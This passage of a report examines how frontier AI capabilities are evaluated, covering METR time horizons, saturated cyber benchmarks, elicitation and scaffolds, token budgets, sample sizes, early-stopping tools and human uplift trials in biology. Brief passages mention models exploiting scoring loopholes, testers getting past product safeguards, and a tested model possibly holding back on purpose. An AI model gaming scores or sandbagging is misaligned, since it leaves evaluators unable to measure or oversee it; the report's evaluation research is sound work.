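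It is also unclear how far these results apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are scored automatically and rarely penalize a single mistake. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Differences in how the companies choose and time tasks may explain some of this gap, but it is too large to ignore. The models could still be dangerous, because some dangerous tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, are easy to check and so resemble METR's tasks more than office work.

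### When models pass nearly everything

Even a well-designed test can lose much of its value through saturation, which happens when models pass nearly all of its tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes about half the time, so it needs some tasks that the model usually fails. If the longest task takes people 16 hours and the model passes everything, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200. The test then gives a lower limit on the model's ability but not an upper limit, which safety decisions often depend on.

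METR's recent measurements show how quickly this can happen. In January 2026, METR more than doubled its number of long tasks, from 14 to 31. It reports that this reduced the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Changing the tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. A week after METR published the new suite, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. The upper end was more than five times the central estimate, a higher ratio than for Opus 4.5 on either version of the suite.

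An interval that wide can't distinguish a model that can do half a day's work from one that can do a week's. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR needed tasks of 16 hours to five days and asked why it had added so few. Part of the reason is probably the cost of baselines and the difficulty of inventing week-long tasks that software can score.

When an established suite stops working, evaluators may have to rely on very little evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One well-chosen task can reveal a large improvement, but it covers only a small part of AI research.

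In November 2026, METR published a new suite with much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. The full title of the report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite can test more capable models partly because METR estimated most of the human completion times instead of measuring them, and it still has few judgement tasks.

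At 3.6 months per doubling, models will catch up in about seven months with a suite that covers tasks four times as long as they can handle today. If designing, timing and checking the next suite also takes seven months, METR has to start on it as soon as it publishes the last one.

Cyber tests have the same problem. Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, the company considered those benchmarks "useless". Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a harder benchmark in June 2026 that measures whether models can carry out several kinds of offensive operation. Cisco built its own because it had no better way to measure its security models. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't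 keep up* that if every model gets 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark.

A harder cyber test can also be expensive before anyone writes any code. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a version of a popular benchmark that requires models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. Once somebody publishes a flaw, the evaluator needs a replacement, because later models may have been trained on the details. One frontier company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save the purchase price, but the model would be searching other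 people's systems rather than a controlled test environment.

### How much of the work can AI do?

In its November study, METR tested the most ambitious kind of automation by asking models to design new evaluations for its own research. Its staff scored the results and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving, though. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this exercise, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. The bar was presumably lower than what METR would require to use a design. A model that can't design a whole evaluation may still write good variations on a task that an expert has designed.

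Building environments looks more promising, because much of it is ordinary software engineering. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR reports that agents can complete versions of this task that would take people weeks. An agent that can do this can probably also set up most of a simulated hospital network. The designer can easily check whether the machines start and the accounts work, but it is harder to check whether the network resembles a real hospital's or contains an accidental shortcut that makes the task trivial.

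MirrorCode also shows that testers can create long tasks by having a model copy existing programs. Such programs are plentiful, and testers can score each copy by running it alongside the original and comparing the results. This removes much of the labour of writing and scoring tasks, though it tests only skills that resemble copying a program.

Statistics can replace some of the human timing used to estimate how hard tasks are. Fithian used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that infers how hard each question is from who gets it right. Given enough results from different models, it can rank tasks by difficulty for AI without timing any more people. It can't express that difficulty in human hours, and it provides little information about a new task that every model fails. An AI model could guess how long a person would take, but its guesses would need checking against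 measured human times, and METR has very few of those for long tasks.

Models can also help find scoring bugs, sometimes without being asked. When a model gets a high score by exploiting a loophole, a designer who reads the transcript can see where the loophole is. Designers can also search for loopholes deliberately by telling a model to get full marks without doing the task. There is little public evidence on how many bugs such a search misses, and the missed ones matter most. AI's usefulness is better established in the analysis afterwards. ErnestScribbler had AI write practically all the code for the reanalysis of METR's data, and developed the ideas for it jointly with AI.

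### Testing an ability that nobody has

As models overtake the people who test them, designers will want tests of abilities that neither they nor their AI assistants have. They can write a valid test if success is easier to recognise than to achieve. For example, someone who could never recreate a complex program can still check whether a model's copy gives the same results as the original. Similarly, EquiStamp's staff could test whether a model finds unpublished software flaws without being able to find them themselves, because the flaws they bought would serve as an answer key. A model could write such tests by starting from something with a known answer and hiding the answer. A person would still need to judge whether finding hidden answers is close enough to the real danger, since a flaw planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that programmers have overlooked for years.

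Judgement is much harder to test. If a model proposes a line of research that is better than anything its graders would have chosen, they may mark it down because they don't understand it, or give high marks to a worse proposal that is more persuasive. AI graders don't yet solve this. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November study. The test's designers could wait to see whether the research succeeds, but that might take months or years, and the developer wants to release the model in weeks. They could also test smaller skills they know how to mark, such as spotting an error in an experiment, and then argue that a model with all of these skills would have good judgement. That argument would rest on their own idea of good judgement, and a model that reached good decisions another way could fail the test.

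## Why is a model's full capability hard to find, and can fewer runs do it?

Even on a well-designed test, a low score is reassuring only if elicitation has ruled out reasons for failure other than inability, such as a clumsy prompt or too few tokens. Elicitation is expensive because testers have to try each new prompt, tool or token budget on many tasks, often several times, to tell whether it helped.

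### How testers get a model to do its best

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model can break into a simulated company network. The developer gives the team a helpful-only version, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for inability. Outside testers who have only the public product must get past its safeguards themselves, a step the AI Security Institute lists among its elicitation methods.

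Engineers then build a scaffold, deciding which tools the model can use, how it recovers from errors, and what happens when the record of its work grows too long for it to read at once. After some trial runs, they read the transcripts and fix what went wrong. Many faults have little to do with the skill being tested. Hugging Face reports that errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that people can step in to clear incidental obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs. This helps to find an agent's upper limit, but it is practical only for a few long tasks.

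The team also tries different prompts and settings, such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking the same question in several ways to check that the score doesn't depend on one phrasing. Next, the team gives the model more tokens and more attempts. If the threat is a well-funded attacker, the team may also fine-tune the model, training it further on similar tasks. The developer can do this most easily because it holds the weights, while outside testers depend on the developer for training access.

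All this tuning can also make a score too high. If the team tries 20 scaffolds on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true chance of success is 50% on every task with every scaffold, the best of the 20 would score about 63% on average by luck alone. To avoid this, the AI Security Institute tunes on one set of tasks and measures on another, so it needs more tasks than the final test contains.

Even after careful elicitation, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, and someone with a better scaffold may get more out of it next month. In an early account of its methods, the Institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to approach the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend that companies build safety margins into their thresholds because dangerous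 capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They also note that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even when the model hasn't changed.

Testers rarely have time to do all of this for every risk. The Institute described a three-tier system that starts with light automated tests across many areas. If these show a worrying jump, staff spend one to two weeks on tailored elicitation and some expert red teaming. The most intensive tier can take several weeks. This is a sensible way to ration labour, but a poorly elicited model may not score high enough on the light tests to trigger the careful ones. The Institute listed such false negatives as an open question.

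### How much the scaffold matters

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a small experiment in which three models handled the same 15 customer-service tasks under four scaffolds. GPT-4o scored between 40% and 67%, depending on the scaffold, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 53% and 73%. The ranking also changed, with GPT-4o tying with Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and coming last under another. Some of this variation was probably chance, since a second run of Sonnet 4.6 with an identical set-up scored 87% instead of 73%, a difference of only two tasks.

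A much larger analysis, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It used about 30,000 runs across 22 benchmarks to estimate how reliable each benchmark's rankings are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems (a particular model in a particular scaffold), but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. A benchmark that reliably shows which system works best can therefore be a poor guide to which model is most capable.

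Adding tasks does little to fix this. In a simplified form of their formula, the highest reliability that a benchmark can reach with unlimited tasks is:

highest reliability = M / (M + S/k)

M is the variation between models that persists across scaffolds, S is the variation that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and k is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal, the reliability of a test with one scaffold can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has. Four scaffolds would raise the limit to 0.8. Hardy and colleagues found in their data that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by no more than about 0.10. For rankings across many kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

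Scaffolds also affect cost. Hugging Face cites an experiment by Exgentic, which spent $22,000 testing different agent configurations and found a 33-fold range in cost on identical tasks. Hugging Face attributes this range to the scaffold, although the configurations may also have differed in the model they used. It also estimates that small scaffold choices can multiply costs by ten.

A thorough safety evaluation therefore needs two kinds of run. Testers should keep the scaffold the same to compare a new model fairly with its predecessor. But a scaffold built around an older model's weaknesses may hold the new one back, so to find out how dangerous the new model could be, testers should also look for the scaffold that suits it best. That search is harder to budget for because nobody knows in advance how many scaffolds are worth trying.

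### What fixed computing budgets miss

Every agent test has a limit on tokens, steps, time or money. METR (2026) distinguishes a model's score at a fixed level of spending from its score at the plateau, where further spending brings little improvement. The plateau score is closer to what a safety tester wants to know, but a tester can't report it if the score never stops rising.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much capability the usual limits hide. They tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added AISI's earlier results from two cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models. Each model made five separate runs at each task with the same simple scaffold. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced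 the earlier part with its own summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one version of the experiment, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit from the top of the usual range to the experiment's limit.

| Benchmark | Usual limit per run | Limit in the experiment | Average gain |
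|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

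The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains in software engineering were small, but AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when starting from one million tokens, near the bottom of the usual range. For those benchmarks, the highest of the usual token limits are therefore about right, and the lowest are much too low. On HealthBench, extra tokens barely helped at any point, perhaps because a model can't check a medical answer the way it can check a program by running it.

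The scoring was generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The generous rule makes sense for a cyberattack, where the attacker can see whether the break-in worked and try again if it didn't. It makes less sense for a biology question, because a novice may not know which of ten answers to trust.

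The cyber results are more worrying. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's harder test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A fixed token limit mainly cuts off long tasks, because an agent generally needs more tokens for work that would take a person longer. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on what takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. When AISI raised the limit on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of frontier models rose from about two hours to 14. The time horizon here is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. Newer models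 gained more than older ones, so results at the lower limit also understated the progress between them. The trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, meaning the horizon doubled in about five-eighths of the time.

Raising the limit isn't always expensive. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the testing company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of the 71 short hacking tasks in the later study would cost about $3,550 per model. But success rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the token limit, so each further gain of that size cost twice as much as the last.

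Testers can also divide a fixed number of tokens in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the tokens raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it made little difference on average, and three of the newer models did worse. A tester who tries only one arrangement may therefore miss some of what a model can do with the same number of tokens.

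Budgets can also distort comparisons between models and people. PaperBench tests the ability to reproduce machine-learning papers. joelbkr notes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that researchers with doctorates scored about twice as high on it as the best AI agent, but had four times as long. The difference in time may have been fair in April 2025, when models stopped improving after a few hours, but it would be harder to defend for a model that keeps improving for days.

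### How many tasks make a score precise?

Better elicitation brings a score closer to the model's real ability, but the score will still vary with the choice of tasks and with luck. If a model succeeds on a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about 10 percentage points either way. A score of 50% is therefore compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 60%. To halve the margin, the tester needs four times as many tasks.

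Comparing two models takes more tasks still. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of five points, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If each model gets its own set of tasks, the number of tasks for each is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Hardy and colleagues analyzed nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each with between 33 and 307 tasks. By the same formula, a test with 300 tasks would reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Giving both models the same tasks helps, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the number of tasks needed falls by half, to about 785, which is still far more than most agent benchmarks contain.

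Repeated attempts at the same tasks usually reduce the margin of error less than new tasks would. If a model always solved half of the 100 tasks and always failed the other half, ten attempts at each would produce 1,000 results but no new information, and the margin for tasks of this kind in general would still be ten points. If the model instead had a 50% chance on every task, the 1,000 results would be as good as 1,000 new tasks, and the margin would shrink to about three points. Real models fall in between. If 60% of the variation comes from differences between tasks and 40% from luck, ten attempts at each task would reduce the margin only from 9.8 points to 7.8.

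Repeats are still useful for measuring how consistently the model performs. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score could drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. The lower figure matters to a business that wants a dependable assistant. But an attacker may need only one success, and a model with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 57% of the time. The tester has to decide whether to measure consistency or the chance of at least one success before dividing the budget between tasks and repeats.

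### Stopping when the answer is clear enough

Ending a run when the model stops making progress can save money. McFadyen and colleagues used a second AI model to compare successive answers, and ended a run when three or more in a row meant the same thing. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs ended this way instead of using up their tokens. The saving depends on how accurately the second model recognises repeated answers, which may vary by benchmark.

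Irregular has suggested another guide for setting the token limit, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This tends to be high when the limit is too low for the model to finish, fall as the limit rises, and rise again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that would fail anyway. The limit with the lowest cost per success is a sensible budget for judging what an attack would cost. Some tasks may need longer, less economical runs, so this budget may not reveal everything the model can do.

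Evaluators can also stop the whole test early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI tool that works with Inspect, the Institute's open-source testing software. Evaluators normally choose the number of tasks and repeats in advance and run all of them. With optstop, they choose how precise the result has to be, and the software stops the test once it reaches that precision.

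For each task, the tool estimates the model's chance of success and calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value given the results so far. When the range is narrow enough, the tool stops repeating that task. It also combines the results from all tasks in a group, such as one model on one benchmark, and stops testing the group when the overall estimate is precise enough. In Pilditch's experiments, the target was a 97% interval no more than five points wide. The tool can also stop if the interval stops shrinking before it reaches the target. If neither happens, the test runs to its planned end.

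Stopping early is risky when success is rare. After 100 failures in a row, the software could stop and report that the model can't do the task, even if attempt 110 would have worked. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target, which makes it much less likely to stop early. Pilditch tested this safeguard on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it.

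The main experiment had nine settings, which combined three kinds of score (pass or fail, a rating from 0 to 10, and a continuous scale) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, or about 2,000 trials. Pilditch ran every trial but recorded where the tool would have stopped, so he could compare the shortened test with the full one.

| Kind of score | Trials saved | Average difference from the full score |
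|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59% to 84% | 0.6 points |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 57% to 92% | 0.1 points |
| Continuous | 93% to 97% | 1.1 points |

Across all nine settings, the tool cut the number of trials by an average of 81%. Its scores differed from those of the full evaluation by an average of 0.6 points out of 100, and by 2.2 at most. The reduction was smaller for pass-or-fail tests than for continuous ones because each pass-or-fail result carries less information. Medium scores generally took more trials to estimate than very high or low ones.

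*Optimal stopping*, AISI's announcement of the tool, says the tool saved these trials "without impacting score estimates", which is a little too strong. When Pilditch compared the shortened and full tests question by question, six of the nine settings met his standard for equivalence, and the other three were inconclusive. Pooling all nine gave an average effect very close to zero, which is good evidence that the method has no general bias, but weaker evidence about any single test. In separate simulations of pass-or-fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

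Frontier agent tests also might not save as much. The experiment used questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, and its models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now very old. It also had ten attempts per question to cut from, while an evaluator who can make only one or two attempts at each long task has much less to cut. The tool doesn't shorten individual runs, and its interval mostly describes the average over the tasks in the test. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the choice of tasks creates an uncertainty of about seven points either way, which stopping early can't remove.

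Even so, the savings could be large. If the pass-or-fail results carried over to a cyber test with 2,000 runs at $10 each, the bill would fall from $20,000 to between about $3,200 and $8,200. An evaluator can check this at little cost. AISI suggests first applying the tool to old results, then running it alongside a full test, and letting it stop tests only after its estimates have proved accurate. The money saved could pay for new tasks or higher token limits, which would improve the evaluation more than a tenth attempt at an easy question.

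### Choosing fewer tasks

The other approach is to leave out tasks that would add little information. In item-response theory, a pass-or-fail task gives the most information when the model has an even chance of passing. In the simplest version, the information is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. A task with a 50% chance gives 0.25 and one with a 95% chance gives about 0.05, so the first gives about as much information as five of the second. An adaptive test uses this to choose each task, picking a harder one after the model passes and an easier one after it fails.

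A test made of short questions can be cut to a small fraction of its length. Hugging Face reports that a method called tinyBenchmarks reduced one test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Pilditch cites work by Li and colleagues that cut the number of questions by up to 90% by choosing the most informative ones for each model. These methods usually need a bank of questions whose difficulty is already known from testing many other models. A new test of weapons knowledge has no such bank, and its owners may not want to run it on dozens of models to create one.

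Agent benchmarks can't be shortened as much. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) took eight agent benchmarks and tried keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. Seven benchmarks had enough of these tasks, and the rule shortened them by 44% to 70%, leaving 373 of 1,006 tasks in total. For new agents added over time, rankings on the shortened benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.95 with rankings on the full ones. But when Ndzomga used small sets of tasks to predict the actual scores of agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, even the best selection method for each benchmark explained only about 65% of the variation on average.

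The rule is therefore useful for a public leaderboard but risky for a safety test. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to know what it can do, not just whether it ranks above the last one. The rule works largely because it drops the hardest tasks, which add noise to a ranking because almost every agent fails them. In a safety test, a dangerous new ability would show up first on those tasks.

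Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which older models always passed 30, sometimes passed 40 and never passed the other 30. If a tester keeps only the middle 40, a new model that passes all of them will score 100%, whether it can solve 20 of the hardest tasks or none. Ndzomga acknowledges that a large jump in capability can invalidate the chosen tasks, and recommends going back to the full benchmark when that happens. Near-perfect scores on the short test would be a warning sign, but a model that improved only on the hardest tasks and stayed average on the rest would not produce them.

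Adaptive tests handle a jump in capability somewhat better, since the software can keep offering harder tasks as long as the model passes. But if no earlier model has solved a task, the tester knows it is hard but not how hard. Optstop doesn't depend on older models in this way, because by default it uses the new model's own results. However, it could stop before a rare success occurs, and its safeguard doesn't apply to success rates above 1%, even though 2% might be enough for an attacker. A reasonable compromise is to use the short versions for frequent checks during training and to run all of the hardest tasks, with generous token limits, before release.

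A larger saving would come from using a model's results with a small token budget to predict what it can do with a large one. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If success rises steadily with each doubling of the limit, a few short runs could be enough to estimate the rate of increase. But some models' success rates level off early while others' keep rising, and a model will always fail in short runs at a task that needs 30 million tokens. AISI says it is developing such forecasts and still lists their accuracy as an open question.

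### Can AI agents do the elicitation?

Much of elicitation is trial and error with software, so an AI agent could plausibly do it. The agent would read transcripts of failed runs, rewrite the prompt or the scaffold, run the tasks again and keep the changes that worked. The strongest models already do software projects much larger than a typical scaffold. There is less evidence on elicitation itself, and that evidence covers only parts of the job.

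McFadyen and colleagues automated two of these parts. The models wrote the summaries that kept long runs going and, when they had no feedback, decided whether to revise an answer or try something new. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the models submit more than one answer raised the success rate by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the software told them whether they were right. The models could therefore find some of the improvement on their own, but less than half. In a small pilot, an AI model that chose the best of several answers also recovered much of the gap on some benchmarks. These results don't show that an agent could design a better scaffold than an experienced engineer.

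Further training is a harder step to automate. joelbkr discusses a benchmark that gives AI agents up to ten hours to make a base model, one that has had only its initial training, more useful. Their results are compared with the developer's own finished version of the same model. Longer runs tended to produce better results, but even agents that used the full ten hours would have spent orders of magnitude less than the developers did. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether agents are worse at this work or had too small a budget. joelbkr also thinks the agents were probably under-elicited themselves, which suggests that a tester who hands elicitation to an agent will have to elicit the agent first.

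Automation would save labour but could use more computing, because an agent can try many more ideas than a person can. Testing 20 scaffolds on 50 tasks at $10 a run would cost $10,000 before the final measurement began. Trying more scaffolds also makes it more likely that the best one scored well by luck, so the tester would need to measure it on tasks the agent could not access. If the agent is the model being tested, the tester also has to consider whether it might hold back on purpose.

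A fair trial would give an agent and a team of experts the same model, practice tasks and computing budget, then compare the best scores each can get on tasks neither has seen. The trial should include models with an unusual strength that standard scaffolds miss, since an agent that only repeats well-known tricks would do well on ordinary models and fail on the ones that matter most. If the agent matched the experts on those too, developers could afford tailored elicitation for every risk, instead of saving it for the areas where a quick test had already shown cause for concern.

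## When are human participants and subject experts needed?

Elicitation shows what a model can do when a skilled tester uses it, but some of the most important thresholds concern less skilled people. Anthropic's CB-1, for instance, concerns people with only a basic technical background. Testing the model alone can show that it gives the right answers, but not whether such a person would ask the right questions, notice a wrong answer or manage the practical work, or whether they would have done just as well with a search engine.

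A human uplift trial measures this directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies improvement, and a model can also mislead people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews public trials, including one in which teams with AI scored 6% lower than teams without it, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

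### How a trial works

As with an automated test, the researchers first decide which kind of attacker they are worried about. James Zhang found that companies' safety frameworks differ greatly in how they describe this attacker. Magic, an AI coding company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while others refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Without these details, nobody can tell which attackers the result applies to.

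The researchers then recruit people who fit the description and assign them to the groups at random. The control group needs web search and other ordinary resources, or the researchers will credit the model with help that participants could have found without it. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend running the model alone on the same tasks, to see whether the people add anything to its answers.

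Trials also need harmless proxy tasks, which are often their weakest part because success on the proxy may not predict success on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. This is still only a proposal, and their worked example uses assumed numbers.

Participants inevitably know whether they have the model, and this may affect how hard they try. A good trial hides which participants had the model from the people who score the work. The researchers also register the main outcome and the analysis before they see the results, which stops them from choosing the most striking comparison afterwards.

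### Why size costs money

Suppose, as an illustration, that 20% of people succeed at a task without the model and 35% succeed with it. Researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people they need in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.15² ≈ 135

That is 270 people in total. If the model raised success only to 27.5%, half the original improvement, the study would need about 500 people in each group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. This would increase each group in the original example to about 224 people.

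Each participant in a laboratory trial is expensive. The largest public trial took place in 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions. That is about 22,600 hours of participants' time, roughly 15 times what METR collected for its HCAST tasks. One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), said the trial cost $1.9 million, or about $84 per participant hour, and took a team of four more than a year.

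The team needed a fully equipped laboratory, safety training for every participant and approval from an ethics board. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and on whether the results were safe to publish. Because the models' safety filters were switched off, participants could use them only during sessions, on devices that the study supplied.

The organiser nevertheless considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can run such an operation, a bigger obstacle than money. The same note estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading set of automated questions, cost $0.4 million to build and that another, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million. An evaluator can rerun a question set on every new model, but models now tend to outscore human experts on these tests within months.

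### What recent trials found

Three trials show how much the results depend on the task. Active Site's participants did laboratory work related to building a virus, using a harmless virus. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic asked small groups to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which graders at the consultancy Deloitte scored against a detailed rubric.

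| Trial | Participants and time | Main result (95% interval) | Age of models when results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | 153 novices, eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Six months to a year |
| Computer-based problems | 57 novices, up to 13 hours a task | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high with AI (2.63 to 6.87) | About nine months or more |
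| Written plans | Groups of 8 to 10, up to two days | Scores 2.5 times as high with Claude Opus 4 (statistically significant) | New |

The laboratory trial was too small to settle whether AI gave a modest advantage. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder, and the control group's success rate was only 6.6%. At that rate, a trial would need about 317 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. It would need only about 53 in each group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a worrying effect. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to succeed, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

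Some results suggested that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62).

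On the computer-based problems, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets where a comparison was possible, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. But the models often did better alone. On one molecular biology test, they scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%, so testing only the models would have overstated what the novices could achieve. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model-only test would have understated the novices' performance, because they scored 28% with AI and the best model alone scored 21%.

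One explanation for the weak laboratory result is that novices lacked practical skills that a chatbot can't easily teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 29 went on to use materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the hands-on part was less of a barrier than it had seemed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poor prompts, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger effect.

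The success rates alone would not have revealed this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and argues that uplift studies should aim to describe in detail how people use AI, rather than aim for statistical power, because regulators and designers don't need a single yes-or-no answer. Good records are valuable, but a company that uses a trial to argue that its model is below a threshold needs a reasonably precise estimate of the effect.

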